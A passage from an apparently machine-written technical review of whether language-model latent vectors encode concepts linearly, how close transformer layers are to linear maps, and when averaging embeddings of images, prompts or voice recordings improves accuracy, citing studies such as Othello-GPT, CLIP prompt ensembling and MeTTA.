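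Their steering experiment provides little evidence about how nonlinear layers handle altered vectors. They changed the last layer's vector, after which the model only takes dot products and applies the softmax, so the log-odds had to change linearly. Steering an earlier layer is a harder test, because the remaining nonlinear layers have to process a vector that training never produced. Even that tests only ordinary vectors shifted along one direction, not averages of unrelated inputs.

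### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced it, reported that nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's latent vectors but linear probes did poorly. This looked like a clear case of nonlinear representation.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network but changed the probes' labels. The earlier probes had classified each square as black, white or empty, while the new ones classified it as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.

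| Labels | Type of probe | Accuracy, worst layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels contain the same information if we know whose turn it is, but converting one into the other requires a multiplication. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour is the product mt, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. Black squares have (m, t) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white squares have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, and if the four combinations are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication. A linear probe that found every empty square and guessed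 the colours of the others would score about 73% over a whole game, close to the 75% that the linear probes for colour reached.

Nanda and colleagues then changed the network's record of single squares by adding a probe direction to the residual stream at each layer. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, the network averaged 2.72 errors before they added the vector for the flipped square and 0.10 after. A more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe left 0.12 errors. When they added the direction for "empty" to erase a piece, the average fell from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

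Othello-GPT also shows that probing and steering can give different results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained smaller versions, including a single-layer one that still made legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the board from the single-layer model's latent vectors about as accurately as from the first layer of the larger networks. However, the choice of moves depended on this information only in a four-layer version, not in the single-layer one.

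### Common and rare relations

Whether a concept is linear also seems to depend on how often it occurred in training. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as a country and its capital or a musician and their instrument. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation by

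o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the latent vector of the subject, such as "Miles Davis", at a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". This is a more flexible form of linearity than the constant offset of word analogies, because W can also rotate and stretch the subject's vector. To find W, they calculated the slope of the model's computation at eight example subjects, averaged the eight slopes and rescaled the result. If the slope changed a lot from one subject to another, no single W would fit them all.

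Their main test was a form of steering, in which they used the fitted map to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would predict another musician's instrument, such as the guitar. They recorded how often such edits succeeded, and counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data. They took both measurements for two versions of OLMo, a language model with public training data, and for the older model GPT-J. For OLMo, they repeated the measurements at eight points during training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens.

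The success rate correlated most strongly with how often the subject and object appeared together (0.82), compared with 0.66 for appearances of the subject and 0.59 for appearances of the object. Average success exceeded 90% once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 joint appearances for the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the OLMo model with 1 billion. It didn't matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training.

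Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time. The model must therefore retrieve many of these facts in a way that a single linear map does not capture.

The link was strong enough to estimate frequency from linearity. Using only the linearity scores, a formula fitted to OLMo estimated how often a word had appeared in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases. A formula based on the model's output probabilities was that accurate in 42% of cases. Merullo and colleagues measured frequencies but did not vary them, so these results are correlations, and common relations may be easier to represent linearly for some reason other than their frequency.

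### Why training might favour directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that linear structure follows from predicting the next token with a softmax. In the paper's simplified model of language, each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female. A text determines some of the next token's concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

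The first part of the argument uses the log-odds equation above. Suppose that in every text that leaves the sex open, the odds of male to female are the same for king and queen as for man and woman. Then γ(king) − γ(queen) and γ(man) − γ(woman) have the same dot product with the latent vector of every such text, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those latent vectors. Pennington and colleagues reasoned similarly about "ice" and "steam", with context words in place of whole texts. The assumption of equal odds holds if all concepts are independent, but independence is unrealistic because a ruler is more likely than a nurse to be male.

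The second part doesn't require independence. Some texts determine the sex, so the wrong word should have zero probability. The softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the two output vectors. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent, the standard training method, gradually turns this difference towards the one direction that separates the two groups of texts by the widest margin. The king–queen and man–woman differences have to separate the same texts, so they end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified part of the training problem, in which the text vectors stay fixed. In their simulations, linear structure also appeared when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random.

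The model in these proofs has no layers. It looks up each text's vector in a table and passes it directly to the softmax, so the result covers only a language model's last layer. As an example of the stronger evidence from middle layers, Lee and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who probed and steered six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15. Most known nonlinear representations, however, come from last layers.

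Nanda and colleagues suggested that language models may store properties as directions because each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, which makes properties stored this way easy to pick out. This reason would apply at every layer, but they left a full explanation to future work.

### Objections and replies

Othello-GPT seems to be a good example of Lee and colleagues' complaint that the weak form of the hypothesis is nearly irrefutable. When linear probes for one feature failed, researchers kept the hypothesis and changed the feature. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of feature is partly arbitrary. They imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is nonlinear in distance but linear in squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation.

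One reply is that the new labels led to a prediction that could have failed, that adding the vector for "mine" would change which moves the network makes. In the discussion under the post, Smith narrowed the claim, explaining that "well supported" meant only that researchers can often find fairly uncontroversial examples of linear directions. Smith added that the strong form has the advantage of being open to counterevidence. Some counterevidence already exists, such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week.

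Lee and colleagues' own solution is to make each claim specific enough to fail. Under their definition, a layer represents a feature y(x) linearly if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average of ℓ(Wh(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

over a stated set of inputs, where h(x) is the latent vector, ℓ measures the error and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, the middle layers of Othello-GPT represent "mine" and "yours" linearly, with an error of about 1%, but the linear probes for colour are wrong about 25% of the time. The definition treats use as a separate claim that requires an intervention. The one-layer Othello network satisfies the first claim, at a looser tolerance, but not the second.

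Another objection is that concept directions can be nearly perpendicular for reasons unrelated to meaning. Park and colleagues predicted that concepts which can vary independently, such as sex and language, should be perpendicular once the space is suitably rescaled, and most of their directions nearly were. A follow-up by the same group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and tested over 900 of them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with categories made of unrelated objects and found nearly the same geometry. Joy and sadness were also nearly perpendicular, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Even untrained output vectors gave this result. In the 2,048 dimensions of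 the model that the post examined, random directions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, and the rescaling pushes the vectors further apart.

This makes perpendicularity weak evidence. Park and colleagues can point out that related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not perpendicular in their data, but some of this is automatic because some differences share a term, as French − Spanish and French − German share French. The objection does not affect the alignment of word pairs within a concept. Random differences would also be nearly perpendicular to each other, so it is more striking that pairs lined up for 26 of 27 concepts.

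Yao and colleagues object that researchers rarely say which latent spaces count as equivalent. In a transformer's attention step, for example, the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector determines how much one token draws on another. If we double the first number in every query and halve the first number in every key, all the dot products stay the same, and so does the network's behaviour, but the angles between the queries change. A claim about those angles therefore describes a particular choice of weights rather than the network's behaviour. Park and colleagues had noted the same freedom in the softmax, where a change to the latent vectors can offset a change to the output vectors. They used their rescaling to try to choose one version on principle, but their conditions still allowed many.

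Yao and colleagues also found that single studies switch between definitions. For example, Arditi and colleagues took the mean vector for requests that a model refuses and subtracted the mean vector for requests that it answers. In one experiment they added this difference to latent vectors, so its length mattered. In another they removed the component of latent vectors that lies along it, so only its direction mattered. Both experiments worked, but they support different claims.

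Claims about averages are less affected by this problem. If we stretch, rotate or shift a latent space, the average of the transformed vectors is exactly the transformed average. The choice of coordinates therefore doesn't affect whether the network reads an average correctly, though it can change cosine similarities and norms.

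## How close a transformer's layers are to linear maps

When an engineer averages latent vectors at one layer of a transformer, every later layer processes the average. If all those layers were linear, averaging would cause no curvature error. Measurements of real layers range from almost perfectly linear to strongly nonlinear, partly because researchers have measured different things.

A transformer layer has an attention step and a feed-forward block. The attention step adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of transformed vectors from the tokens it can attend to. The feed-forward block then multiplies each token's vector separately by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as a ReLU to every number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would be equivalent to one. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, so a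 vector x leaves the layer as x + u(x), where u(x) is the total they add. The x term is exactly linear, whatever u is.

### Scores between adjacent layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the vectors of many tokens before and after each layer. They subtracted the mean from each set of vectors and divided each set by its overall size. If X and Y are the resulting tables, with one row per token, the linearity score is

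1 − min‖XA − Y‖²,

where the minimum is over all matrices A, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. A score of 1 means that some matrix converts the first set into the second without error. In all the models they tested, including versions of GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM, the scores were close to 1, typically about 0.99.

Much of this apparent linearity comes from the residual stream. Suppose a layer adds to each input vector a vector one tenth as long that no linear map can predict. The best linear map then simply copies the input, and the unexplained share is 0.01/1.01, so the score is 0.99 even though everything the layer computes is nonlinear. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that real layers add relatively short vectors. When they subtracted each layer's input and scored only what the layer had added, the scores fell markedly. Salfati (2026) took a similar measurement on the language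 model Mistral 7B in *Variance Is Not Importance* and found that a linear map explained 17% of what the first layer added and 93% of what the last layer added.

High scores for single layers also don't make the whole network linear. If each of 32 layers adds an unpredictable vector a tenth as long as its input, a linear map from start to finish explains only 1/1.01³², or 73%, of the final variance. In a real network, replacing a layer with a linear map also changes the inputs of the layers after it. Salfati measured the effect of such replacements on perplexity, a language model's uncertainty about the next token (a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens). Replacing only Mistral's last layer raised perplexity by 1.71. In another test, replacing five layers one after another raised it by 151, and the share of variance that the linear maps explained fell from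 0.94 to 0.60.

In some layers of OPT-1.3B, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that a linear map fits a few tokens much worse than the rest, and they suggest that these rare cases strongly influence the model's behaviour. Their follow-up, *LLM-Microscope* (2025), scored tokens individually and found that linearity correlates strongly with how much information a token's vector contains about its context. The original study also found that linearity gradually decreased while models learned to predict text, then increased when researchers fine-tuned them for specific tasks.

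*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applies the score to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, which both feed image vectors into Mistral 7B. It reports almost perfect linearity for text and images, with a slight decline in later layers for LLaVA-NeXT's images. The text result is almost no evidence of linearity, because it comes from only 16 examples with 1,563 text tokens, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. With fewer vectors than dimensions, some matrix will usually fit any output exactly, even random noise. The 21,964 image vectors are a better test. The paper also reports scores meant to exclude the residual part, but these always equal the original scores. By the paper's formula, they minimise ‖XA − (Y − X)‖², which equals ‖X(A + I) − Y‖², where I is the identity matrix, and A + I can be any matrix because A can. The second score would be informative only if Y − X were normalised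 by its own size.

### Feed-forward blocks on their own

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, wrote BERT's output as a sum of four terms: the input, the attention steps, the feed-forward blocks and the constants. The feed-forward term is the only one that does not reduce to a weighted sum of vectors. They fitted a linear map to each feed-forward block on almost 900,000 tokens, and these maps left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained.

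Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, made similar measurements on three small language models, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. For every block, Whipp recorded about 15,000 pairs of input and output vectors, calculated the best linear map (plus a constant) exactly, and tested it on pairs left out of the fit. The score, R², is the share of the output's variance that the map explains. The exact calculation matters because a linear layer that Whipp trained step by step on one GPT-2 block reached an R² of only 0.25 after 3,000 steps, although the best possible map scores 0.95.

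In GPT-2, R² was 0.996 for block 2 (the third, since numbering starts at 0) but 0.22 for block 8. Pythia-160m has the same size and nonlinear function, but its block 1 scored 0.45, compared with 0.95 in GPT-2, and its block 8 scored 0.82. Whipp concludes that a block's linearity depends on what it learned and not on its architecture. When Whipp replaced the Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles, the patterns hardly changed, and each model's new scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with its original ones.

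Whipp also replaced blocks in the running models with the linear maps. Replacing block 1 raised perplexity by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia, consistent with their scores. But replacing llama-160m's block 0, which has an R² of 0.96, raised perplexity by 76 from a normal level of about 41. Conversely, linear maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance in two blocks of the larger TinyLlama, but using them raised perplexity by just 3 to 5, from about 20. A poor replacement can do little damage because the residual stream carries information around the block, while even a small error in an early block can disturb everything after it.

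*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) found similarly large differences in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Replacing any single feed-forward block in GPT-2 Large with a linear map raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was under 4% for each of layers 7 to 15 but 513% for layer 0. At most positions in a text, the replacement made almost no difference to the prediction, and a small minority of positions accounted for most of the damage. The word alone did not determine which positions these were. For tokens whose predictions had been harmed by the replacement in one set of Wikipedia articles, the harm in other articles had a correlation of only 0.04 with the harm in the original ones. A layer's average score is therefore a poor guide to what the layer will do to a particular vector.

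### How a few large dimensions distort the scores

All these scores weight each direction by its variance. Suppose one of a vector's 768 numbers varies 300 times as widely as each of the others. Its variance is then 90,000 times that of each other number, so a linear map that predicts only this number scores 90,000/90,767, or about 0.99.

A transformer layer can look nearly linear because it passes a few very large values forward almost unchanged. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition of a massive activation, a value that exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size. They occur in very few fixed dimensions and on particular kinds of tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values, one or two directions can account for 50%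 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once a massive activation appears, that token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the following layers, so a linear map can closely reproduce it by copying it from one layer to the next.

To detect the distortion, Whipp calculated R² separately for each of a block's 768 output numbers and took the median. Whipp also counted how many directions a linear map needs to reach 90% of the full score.

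| Feed-forward block | R² | Median R² of single numbers | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |

GPT-2's block 2 has the highest R² for a linear fit of any block in the study, but nearly all of that score comes from one direction. Pythia's block 0 has a lower R² but is close to linear in most of its output.

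Directions with little variance can matter a great deal to a model's predictions. When Salfati kept only 256 of the 768 directions in GPT-2's middle-layer vectors, perplexity rose from 47 to 145, even though those 256 contained about 99.9% of the variance. With only eight directions, which contained about 95% of the variance, perplexity was 3,441. A linear map that explains 99% of the variance could therefore still lose much of the information the model uses to predict text.

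Large shared numbers can also give unrelated vectors a high cosine similarity, as *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) shows for image encoders. If two vectors both have 8,000 in the same position, and their other numbers form perpendicular vectors of length 100, the cosine similarity of the full vectors is 0.9998.

### Exact linear maps for a single input

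In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) constructs a set of matrices for any given text that reproduce a language model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. The method works on models with up to 70 billion parameters and does not change their weights.

The construction relies on the fact that most nonlinear steps in these models multiply a vector by something that itself depends on the input. Attention multiplies vectors by weights, normalisation divides a vector by its size, and the activation functions multiply a number by a gate. Golden runs the model on a text, records all these factors and treats them as constants. What remains is linear, so

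f(x) = J(x)x,

where x contains the input vectors and J(x) is the matrix with the factors frozen at their values for x.

Squaring a number works the same way if we write x² as x·x and freeze the first factor at the input's value. For the input 3, this gives the linear map "multiply by 3", which correctly returns 9. For the input 1, it gives "multiply by 1", which correctly returns 1. The average of the two inputs is 2, whose square is 4, but the frozen maps return 6 and 2.

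For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with average m, the model's output at m is J(m)m, while the average of its separate outputs is ½J(x₁)x₁ + ½J(x₂)x₂. These are guaranteed to be equal if all three matrices are the same, but Golden has to compute new matrices for every text and notes that matrices computed for one input fail even on nearby inputs. For any nonzero x and any output y, some matrix turns x into y, so the existence of an exact matrix is not evidence of linearity. Golden's matrices are useful for showing how a particular prediction came about. For a text about a bridge out of Marin, their strongest directions corresponded to words related to bridges and the Golden Gate.

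### From scores to averages

Whipp's way of splitting a block into a linear part and a remainder shows how far the scores can predict the effect of averaging. If g(x) = Wx + b + ρ(x), where ρ is whatever the linear map misses, then the linear part handles averages exactly and the curvature error is

ρ(m) − average of ρ(vᵢ).

R² measures how large ρ typically is for vectors from ordinary text. The average m may not resemble any of these vectors, so ρ(m) could be large even in a block with a high R². But a large ρ does no harm if it changes little between the vectors and their average.

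In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's vectors A and B from two prompts after the first layer, replaced A with the blend A + α(B − A), and ran the remaining layers. The blend is the average when α = 0.5. They measured how far the final vector moved from the first prompt's original final vector. In a linear network, this distance would grow in proportion to α. For dissimilar prompts, it barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then levelled off. The average of two such vectors lies near the jump, so its output may resemble that of one prompt, the other or neither.

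The flat regions are much larger than the linear patches of a ReLU network. Hundreds or thousands of gates switched sign between two prompts, but there was usually only one jump. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while untrained networks gave nearly straight lines. This agrees with Razzhigaev and colleagues' finding that linearity falls during training.

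Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found a similar pattern in the middle layers of newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved from one natural vector to another along a circle, keeping the length constant, and measured how quickly the output of the next few layers changed. It changed slowly near both vectors and quickly in between. A linear map can't produce this pattern for vectors less than 180 degrees apart, because its output always changes most slowly at opposite points on the circle. The region of rapid change was largely absent between artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the slow regions as a form of error correction, in which later layers pull an unusual vector towards a more ordinary one. An average of two vectors might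 then produce a fluent continuation without preserving the information from both.

There is also some evidence that a transformer's layers partly preserve averages. In *Superposed Decoding*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B a weighted average of the vectors for three possible next tokens, then compared the output with the same weighted average of the three tokens' separate outputs. The mean cosine similarity was at least 0.6 over the first ten steps. The match was exact at the input, worsened over the first few layers and then gradually recovered. However, unrelated vectors from the same layer often have a cosine similarity above 0.5, so it is unclear how much of the 0.6 reflects additivity.

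Averaging similar inputs seems safer. When Janiak and colleagues blended prompts that differed only in a final word, such as "mist" or "dust", the output of a small Qwen2 model moved in almost a straight line. The difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. The researchers suspect that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts, so vectors that count as near-copies in a small model may not in a large one.

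## Averaging several embeddings of the same image, class or voice

Averaging latent vectors without any training for it improves accuracy most clearly when the vectors are near-copies, such as those of several crops of one photograph. In most of the systems below, the average goes to a linear classifier or a dot product, whose output for an average is exactly or almost exactly the average of its outputs for the individual vectors. The gains are therefore better evidence about the encoder's errors than about how nonlinear layers process an average.

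### Several views of one image

*Mean Embeddings with Test-Time Data Augmentation for Ensembling of Representations* (Ashukha, Atanov and Vetrov, 2021) tested this on ten pretrained image networks. Its method, MeTTA, makes 10 or 32 randomly altered copies of each image, runs each copy through the network and averages the embeddings. A linear classifier then sorts the averages into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The paper compares MeTTA with the usual method, which embeds only the central part of each image.

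Five of the networks were trained on labelled images. The other five were trained with SimCLRv2, which needs no labels and trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. The table shows the smallest and largest network of each kind.

| Network | Training | Central crop | Average of 10 copies | Average of 32 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (24 million parameters) | Without labels | 71.7% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
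| ResNet-152 (795 million parameters) | Without labels | 79.8% | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 76.6% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| ResNet-152 | With labels | 80.5% | 81.4% | 81.9% |

With 32 copies, all ten networks improved by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points, and ten copies usually provided most of the gain. Using 32 copies takes 32 times as much computation. A variant of the unlabelled ResNet-50 with 35 million parameters reached 74.6% from the central crop alone, so a slightly larger network gave the same improvement with much less computation.

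Ashukha and colleagues trained the classifier on single altered copies, not on averages. They justified this on the grounds that the loss for an average embedding can't exceed the average of the losses for the separate embeddings, so training on single copies also pushes down the loss for averages. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The inequality holds because this loss is convex in the class scores, which are linear in the embedding.

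Suppose there are only two classes, and the correct one is ahead by 3 points for one copy but behind by 1 point for another. The losses are log(1 + e⁻³) = 0.05 and log(1 + e¹) = 1.31, which average 0.68. The average embedding puts the correct class ahead by 1 point, for a loss of 0.31. The inequality holds for any set of vectors and any linear classifier. It doesn't guarantee that the average beats the central crop or that accuracy rises, so experiments were needed to show both.

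An older technique, test-time augmentation, averages the predictions for the altered copies instead of their embeddings. Averaging the class scores gives exactly the same result as MeTTA, because the classifier is linear. Averaging the probabilities computed from those scores can give a different result, but Ashukha and colleagues found that it performs roughly as well, so they treat classification as a sanity check. The advantage of averaging embeddings is that it produces another embedding, which we can also use to search for similar images.

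For image search, however, the choice of copies matters more. Averaging the embeddings of one image at several sizes improved the results, but averaging over ordinary random crops and flips made them worse, possibly because a crop of a building is still recognizably a building but may lack the details that distinguish it from other buildings. The method also needs changes for networks that produce a separate vector for each position in the image, because the same position shows different things in different crops.

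Ashukha and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because training makes networks only partly insensitive to cropping. Predictions for visually similar classes can change from one crop to the next, and averaging moves the embedding away from the unstable borders between those classes. This would also explain why the largest network trained without labels gained less than the smallest, if larger networks are less sensitive to cropping.

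### Several sentences for one class

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, we embed sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and choose the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. This requires no labelled examples, but the result depends on the wording of the sentence, or prompt. *LGCA* (Cao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which adding the article "a" before the class name raised accuracy by up to 6%.

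Instead of looking for the best prompt, we can average many. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives the usual formula. If t₁ to tₖ are the embeddings of k sentences about one class, each scaled to length 1, the class vector is

w = m/|m|, where m = (t₁ + … + tₖ)/k.

CLIP's text encoder learned from single captions, so it was not trained to have its embeddings averaged. Averaging adds almost no computation at test time because the class vectors can be computed once and used for every photograph.

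On ImageNet, CLIP's developers reported a gain of 1.3 points from using "a photo of a…" instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 points from averaging 80 prompts. These gains vary between versions of CLIP. In *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025), Chen, Yu and colleagues report that the ViT-B/16 version had an accuracy of 64.18% with the bare name, 66.92% with one prompt and 68.57% with the average of 80, so averaging added 1.65 points.

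Averaging still helps much better models, though less. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested SigLIP 2, a 2025 successor of CLIP, with eight prompts. The bare class name, one of the eight, gave an accuracy of 83.38%. The best prompt, "itap of a…" (short for "I took a picture"), gave 84.53%. The average embedding reached 85.09%, while the mean accuracy of the eight prompts used separately was about 82.2%. The improvements followed the same pattern in all five models tested.

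Even prompts that did poorly on their own, such as "A origami…" (79.94%) and "a … in a video game" (80.01%), improved the averaged embedding. We would expect this if each prompt adds its own error to a shared class direction, since errors in different directions partly cancel.

### Averaging embeddings or averaging scores

Prompt averaging involves almost no curvature error, because the reader only takes a dot product. If v is the embedding of a photograph, scaled to length 1, then

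v·m = (v·t₁ + … + v·tₖ)/k,

so comparing the photograph with the average vector gives the average of its similarities to the separate prompts. The only difference comes from the final division by |m|. Some descriptions of the method leave this step out, such as the one by Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*.

Rescaling can change the prediction because prompt embeddings vary more for some classes than for others. Suppose the 80 prompt embeddings for one class have an average pairwise cosine of 0.9, and those for another have 0.7. By the earlier formula for shrinkage, their averages have lengths of 0.95 and 0.84. If a photograph has an average similarity of 0.25 to the first class's prompts and 0.24 to the second's, the prediction without rescaling is the first class. Rescaling changes the scores to 0.26 and 0.29, so the prediction becomes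 the second class.

*Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) found that averaging embeddings worked better overall than averaging scores. Averaging scores was 1 to 3 points less accurate on two datasets and at most 0.3 points more accurate on two others. If the scores were plain similarities, the final rescaling probably accounts for much of the difference.

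Chen and colleagues object that one average can't represent a varied class. CLIP's image embeddings also reflect the background, so photographs of one dog breed can form several clusters, one of them for pictures with water. The average of all the prompts may lie between these clusters. They therefore propose averaging scores instead of embeddings, with a learned weight αᵢ for each prompt vector wᵢ, and fine-tuning the prompt vectors on a few labelled images. But their score for a class is

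α₁cos(v, w₁) + … + αₖcos(v, wₖ) = v·(α₁w₁/|w₁| + … + αₖwₖ/|wₖ|),

which still compares the photograph with a single vector per class. Any advantage must therefore come from the fine-tuning and the learned weights, not from keeping the clusters apart.

Volkov and colleagues also tested keeping the prompts separate instead of averaging them. They stored all 8,000 prompt embeddings and gave each photograph the class of its nearest one, which lowered accuracy from 85.09% to 83.87%. A vote among the eleven nearest prompts reached 84.44%. The noise in each prompt mattered more here than the possible benefit of covering separate clusters with separate prompts.

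Voting on predictions can also help without averaging embeddings. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) classified ImageNet photographs separately with each of seven prompts and took a majority vote, which improved an adapted version of CLIP by about 1.5 to 2 points. As with MeTTA, much of the benefit seems to come from combining several imperfect classifiers, whether or not their embeddings are averaged.

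### Weighted and selected prompts

Some prompts suit a dataset better than others. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (2023) used a pool of 247 prompts, many of them written for other tasks, such as "a street sign with the number…". For a texture dataset, its method gave "itap of a…" a weight of 0.0625, about 15 times an equal share. Weighting is useful with such a pool because a plain average would count every prompt equally, including the many irrelevant ones.

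Weighting prompts changes little if most of them are reasonable. *Leveraging Prediction Entropy for Automatic Prompt Weighting in Zero-Shot Audio-Language Classification* (2026) used 35 handwritten prompts to classify sounds in five datasets. A plain average of the text embeddings had a mean accuracy of 72.1%. Giving more weight to prompts that led to confident predictions raised this to 72.2%, and a majority vote gave 72.0%.

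Selecting the right prompt could help far more than averaging, if we knew how. When Volkov and colleagues used the labels to pick the best of the eight prompts for each class, accuracy rose to 89.96%, nearly five points above the plain average. Picking the best prompt for each photograph gave 91.96%. These figures are upper limits, and part of the apparent gain comes from errors in the labels. For the class "polecat", the origami prompt scored 84% and the second-best prompt 52%, although ImageNet contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the photographs in that class are correctly labelled.

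For medical images, *MedP-CLIP* (2026) likewise reports that a single prompt sometimes beats the average on a particular dataset, but the average is more consistent across datasets. A plain average is therefore a reasonable choice when there are no labelled examples to select prompts with.

Cao and colleagues weight both sides of the comparison. They cut a photograph into random crops, ask a language model for several descriptions of each class, and compare every crop with every description. A crop can be misleading; in their example, one that shows only the orange beak of a Caspian tern has a similarity of 0.72 to a description of a swan. They reduce this problem by weighting each crop according to its similarity to the whole photograph, and then repeat the comparison with enlarged versions of the best crops.

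If cₛ are the crop embeddings with weights wₛ, and dₜ are the description embeddings with weights uₜ, the total score in each round is the sum of wₛuₜ(cₛ·dₜ) over all pairs. This equals

(sum of wₛcₛ)·(sum of uₜdₜ).

Comparing every crop with every description therefore amounts to comparing one weighted average of crops with one weighted average of descriptions.

Averaging prompts can help even when they add no correct information about the class. Cao and colleagues mention WaffleCLIP, which builds its prompts from random strings of letters and still achieves competitive results. This suggests that prompt averaging works partly by cancelling the effects of wording.

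### Several recordings of one voice

Speaker verification systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person. An encoder turns each recording into a speaker vector, and the system compares the vectors, usually by cosine similarity. When a person enrols with several recordings, the system represents them by the average of the recordings' vectors. The standard measure of performance is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects true speakers at the same rate as it accepts impostors.

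Bousquet and Rouvier (2026), in *Entropy-aware logistic regression for fusion of large-scale speaker recognition systems*, measured how the number of recordings affects this rate. They scaled each vector to length 1, averaged them, and scaled the result to length 1 again, as in CLIP's formula. Their test set contained about 241,000 recordings of 2,000 speakers in many languages, and they combined the scores of nine encoders. The last column of the table is calculated as 1.05 + 2.66/n, a formula chosen here to match the first and last measurements.

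| Enrolment recordings (n) | Measured error rate | 1.05 + 2.66/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.71% | 3.71% |
| 3 | 1.98% | 1.94% |
| 5 | 1.60% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 1.32% | 1.32% |

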